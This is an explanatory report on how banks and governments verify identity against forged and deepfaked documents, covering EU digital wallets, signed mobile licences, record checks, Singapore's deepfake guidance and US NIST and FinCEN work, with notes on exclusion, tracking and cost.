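Most countries will miss the deadline. According to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, the EU's cybersecurity agency said no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026. *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reports that Romania had launched one by September, and Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three countries that had delivered one. But on 2 December a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said practically no country would be on time and the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements. These accounts may differ because a country can release an app before anyone can certify it. Ozols now expects the wallet in the first half of 2027.

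### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not show that the person presenting the data is the rightful holder. A thief with a victim's phone and passcode, or a relative who borrows the phone, may be able to use a genuine mobile licence. The service still needs a face comparison or another way to tie the applicant to the record.

A signature also does not show that the issuer's information was correct. If someone obtains a licence with a forged birth certificate, or bribes an employee at the licensing office, the state will sign false data and every later check of the signature will succeed. Das and colleagues consider such failures at issuance rare but potentially systemic. In the worst case, someone would steal the signing key and could then make any number of documents with valid signatures. The issuer could withdraw the key, but that would also invalidate the genuine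 documents signed with it.

Data can also go out of date. After the state has signed the licence, a court may suspend the driver, or the holder may report a phone stolen. Issuers therefore need a way to revoke individual credentials, and NIST added guidelines on this in November 2026.

### Checking official records

Checking an applicant's details against official records catches invented names and altered birth dates without any cryptography on the document. But it is weak against the use of real people's stolen details, which are easy to find. The *Stop Identity Fraud and Identity Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill, cites data breaches in 2023 that affected more than 353 million people. That is more than the US population, so the total must count many people more than once.

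A record that includes the holder's face protects much better. In September 2024 Singapore's central bank and banking association announced that the major retail banks would use the national identity service, Singpass, to check customers' faces in riskier cases. Free Press Journal's *Singapore* reports that a customer's face scan must match national records before the customer can activate a digital token, which approves banking transactions. The check targets criminals who take over existing accounts, and uses no picture of a document.

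Records can also replace the uploaded document when someone opens an account. Tech Edition's *Sumsub announces dual initiatives to strengthen digital trust in Singapore* describes a commercial service that confirms a customer's identity and address from Myinfo, a government store of personal data. Singpass approves each company's request for access separately. Checking records works well for residents of a country with good central records, but much less well for foreigners whose records are elsewhere. A mistake in the record can also shut out an honest person with a genuine document.

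### Singapore's advice on photographs and video

Many services will have to accept photographs for years, so how they collect them still matters. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) covers this in detail in a circular on deepfakes published on 18 September 2025. According to Vinogradov, the circular encourages financial institutions to verify holograms, microprinting and colour-changing inks, and suggests asking for a short video in which the applicant tilts the document.

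A printed copy of a hologram shows the same pattern from every angle, so a forger who has only one convincing picture will struggle to pass a video check. Das and colleagues add that movement and depth can help reveal an injected video, although compression may leave misleading traces. An unpredictable instruction, such as to tilt the card left and then up, also makes it harder to reuse an old recording.

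Little public data is available for testing these checks. Vinogradov describes MIDV-HOLO, the first public collection for studying holograms on identity documents, which has 300 videos based on 20 invented designs. Its attacks include copies with no hologram, copies with a hand-drawn one, and documents with a replacement portrait. The hologram may still behave correctly when the portrait has been replaced, so the service has to check the portrait separately. Hologram checks also don't work on plain plastic identity cards that have no hologram.

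For documents, the circular also advises setting a minimum image resolution, analysing metadata, and checking for inconsistent lighting, shadows or reflections. It recommends comparing a customer's documents with one another and with trusted data, and looking harder at customers whose information is incomplete or impossible to verify. These last two steps do not depend on how realistic a forgery looks, so they should remain useful as image models improve.

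A video of the document being tilted gives little protection if a forger can inject a generated video. *Singapore MAS sounds the alarm on deepfake dangers for FIs*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of the MAS paper, reports that institutions should protect the customer's device against injection, use liveness tests that cover deepfakes, and regularly simulate attacks on their own systems. It also mentions cancellable biometrics, in which a company stores a transformed version of the customer's face data and can replace that version if it is stolen.

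Trusted capture is one way to protect the device. The service's own app operates the camera, and the phone uses a key in its hardware to confirm that the app is unmodified. The app can then sign each picture before sending it. This makes injection harder but does not stop presentation attacks, so the service must still check the document itself.

Linklaters calls the standards "extremely high" and notes that MAS leaves open how a firm should adapt them to its own business. A small lender may find it hard to build all these checks. But the advice has spread beyond banks. *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, from Singapore's Ministry of Law, passes the warnings on to regulated dealers in precious stones and metals, and says that those who do business remotely or across borders are at higher risk.

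### What the United States is doing

American agencies are moving towards signed credentials, partly because of AI. Biometric Update's *NIST shifts focus from mobile driver’s license technology to adoption* reports that NIST's identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, said online identity checks were already difficult and generative AI has made the problem worse.

NIST chose bank accounts as its first test case at the Treasury's suggestion, as Biometric Update's *NIST develops playbook for online use cases of digital credentials* explains. The customer presents a mobile licence once to establish identity, then signs in with a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces the password. *Digital Identities—Mobile Driver’s License (mDL)* (Choong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a working demonstration that also asks for the licence again before high-risk transactions. The draft lists three continuing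 problems: deciding which issuers and verifiers to trust, immature standards and regulatory uncertainty.

The final problem has since become smaller. In September 2026 the Treasury's FinCEN and four banking agencies cleared mobile licences and other government-issued credentials for identifying customers, according to Kimery (2026) in *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks*. But banks must still meet their legal duties when they accept a valid credential, as McConvey (2026) reports in *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance*. Pape (2026), in *Five agencies say banks may accept mobile driver's licenses*, asks whether banks can read the licences in practice.

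Five of the ten largest banks have taken part in NIST's project. In November NIST split its voluntary guide into a general volume and one for financial institutions, and invited comments on both until 20 December.

Permission and technical advice may not be enough to bring mobile licences into wide use, because people have little reason to get one that few places accept, and companies have little reason to accept one that few people have. NIST (2026) says there are still few ways to use them. More than 20 states now accept mobile licences, but relatively few residents have one (Teale, 2026, *Mobile IDs are an 'easy sell,' but state leaders urge more education*). Even in Georgia, 800,000 of about 11 million residents have one (McConvey, 2026, *Georgia mDL, trucker app hit adoption milestones*). Connecticut launched its programme in November, with limited uses.

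The federal government can help by accepting mobile driver's licences itself. Login.gov, its shared sign-in service, now accepts them from Google and Samsung wallets as a defence against deepfakes, according to *Mobile driver's licenses now widely accepted at Login-dot-gov for ID verification* (Will, 2026).

The bill that cites the 2023 breaches, introduced in Congress in January 2026 by Representatives Pete Sessions and Bill Foster, would have the Treasury give states grants for digital licences and other identity credentials, but it does not specify an amount. It justifies the spending partly by citing $394 billion of suspicious transactions in 2023 that FinCEN linked to compromised identities. That figure is the value of the transactions banks reported, not the amount stolen, and it covers far more than forged documents.

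### Exclusion, tracking and cost

Some people do not have a suitable phone, and others lack the papers needed to get any official credential. The American bill would require states to spend at least 10% of their grants on helping people obtain the necessary documents. States could not use the money to make digital licences compulsory, to stop issuing physical ones, or to issue licences to unauthorised immigrants, who would need another way to prove their identity. In the EU, RIA says the wallet is voluntary and generally free, and that Estonians can keep using their identity cards and Mobile ID.

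These guarantees are valuable, but they do not ensure that the alternatives stay convenient. A bank that does not formally require a wallet could still open accounts instantly for wallet users and make everyone else wait a week.

Privacy groups worry more about tracking. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings that the EU digital identity wallet's safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track. GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* reports that two of the critics, EDRi and epicenter.works, argued in March 2026 that draft rules weakened the promise of untraceability and added mandatory facial biometrics.

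Selective disclosure only partly answers this concern. A customer may reveal nothing except being over 18, but if the phone shows the same signature to two shops, they can compare records and see that the same person visited both. Issuers can reduce this risk by giving each phone many single-use credentials. Newer cryptographic methods can instead prove that a valid signature exists without revealing it. If the verifier contacts the issuer at every check, the issuer also learns where people use their documents. Verifiers can avoid this by downloading a general list of revoked credentials, although the list may be slightly out of date.

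Cost is a serious obstacle for issuers. According to the bill, state and local agencies lack the resources to follow NIST's guidance, and fixing the weaknesses will take decades without a change. Latvia still has to procure the software for its wallet. Banks also have to pay for new systems while keeping the old ones for everyone without a signed credential.

Criminals are also likely to move to weaker targets. Someone who can no longer pass off an edited licence may take over an existing account or use a forged birth certificate to get a genuine licence. Money spent on signatures will therefore achieve less if licensing offices continue to accept poor evidence. Attacks on accounts and licensing offices are already possible, so this shift is a reason to protect the whole process rather than to keep trusting pictures.

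### Choosing a combination of checks

| Check | What it stops | Whom it excludes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | Changed data and portraits; copied chips, if the chip has its own key | People without a chip document or a phone that can read it | A reader and the issuing countries' certificates |
| Signed QR code | Changed data and invented holders | People whose documents have no signed code | Software that checks the signature, and a face comparison |
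| Mobile licence or wallet | Changed data and copies on another phone | People without a suitable phone or a participating issuer | Issuers, apps and banks that support the same standards |
| Official records | Invented or altered details; impostors, if the record includes a face | Many foreigners and people with wrong or missing records | Legal access to current, accurate data |
| Tilted video | Simple printed copies and still pictures | People with poor cameras or difficulty holding a card steady | A document with a hologram, and software that knows its design |
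| Trusted capture | Many injected images and videos | People with older or modified phones | A secure app that can verify the device |

Signed data is the best defence against edited documents, but only if applicants have to provide it. If a bank accepts either a signed mobile licence or a photograph of a physical one, forgers will send the photograph.

Accepting both signed credentials and photographs of documents can still help the bank. Suppose it has 10,000 applicants, including 100 forgers, and 80% of the honest ones use signed credentials. The other 2,080 applicants, including all the forgers, send photographs, so the share of forgeries among the photographs rises from 1% to almost 5%. But the bank has far fewer photographs to examine and can spend more time on each.

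The 1,980 honest people in this smaller group would face the extra suspicion, and many might be foreigners or people who cannot afford a newer phone. A bank could let them visit a branch, where an employee can examine the document by hand, but this costs more and does not help people who live far away.
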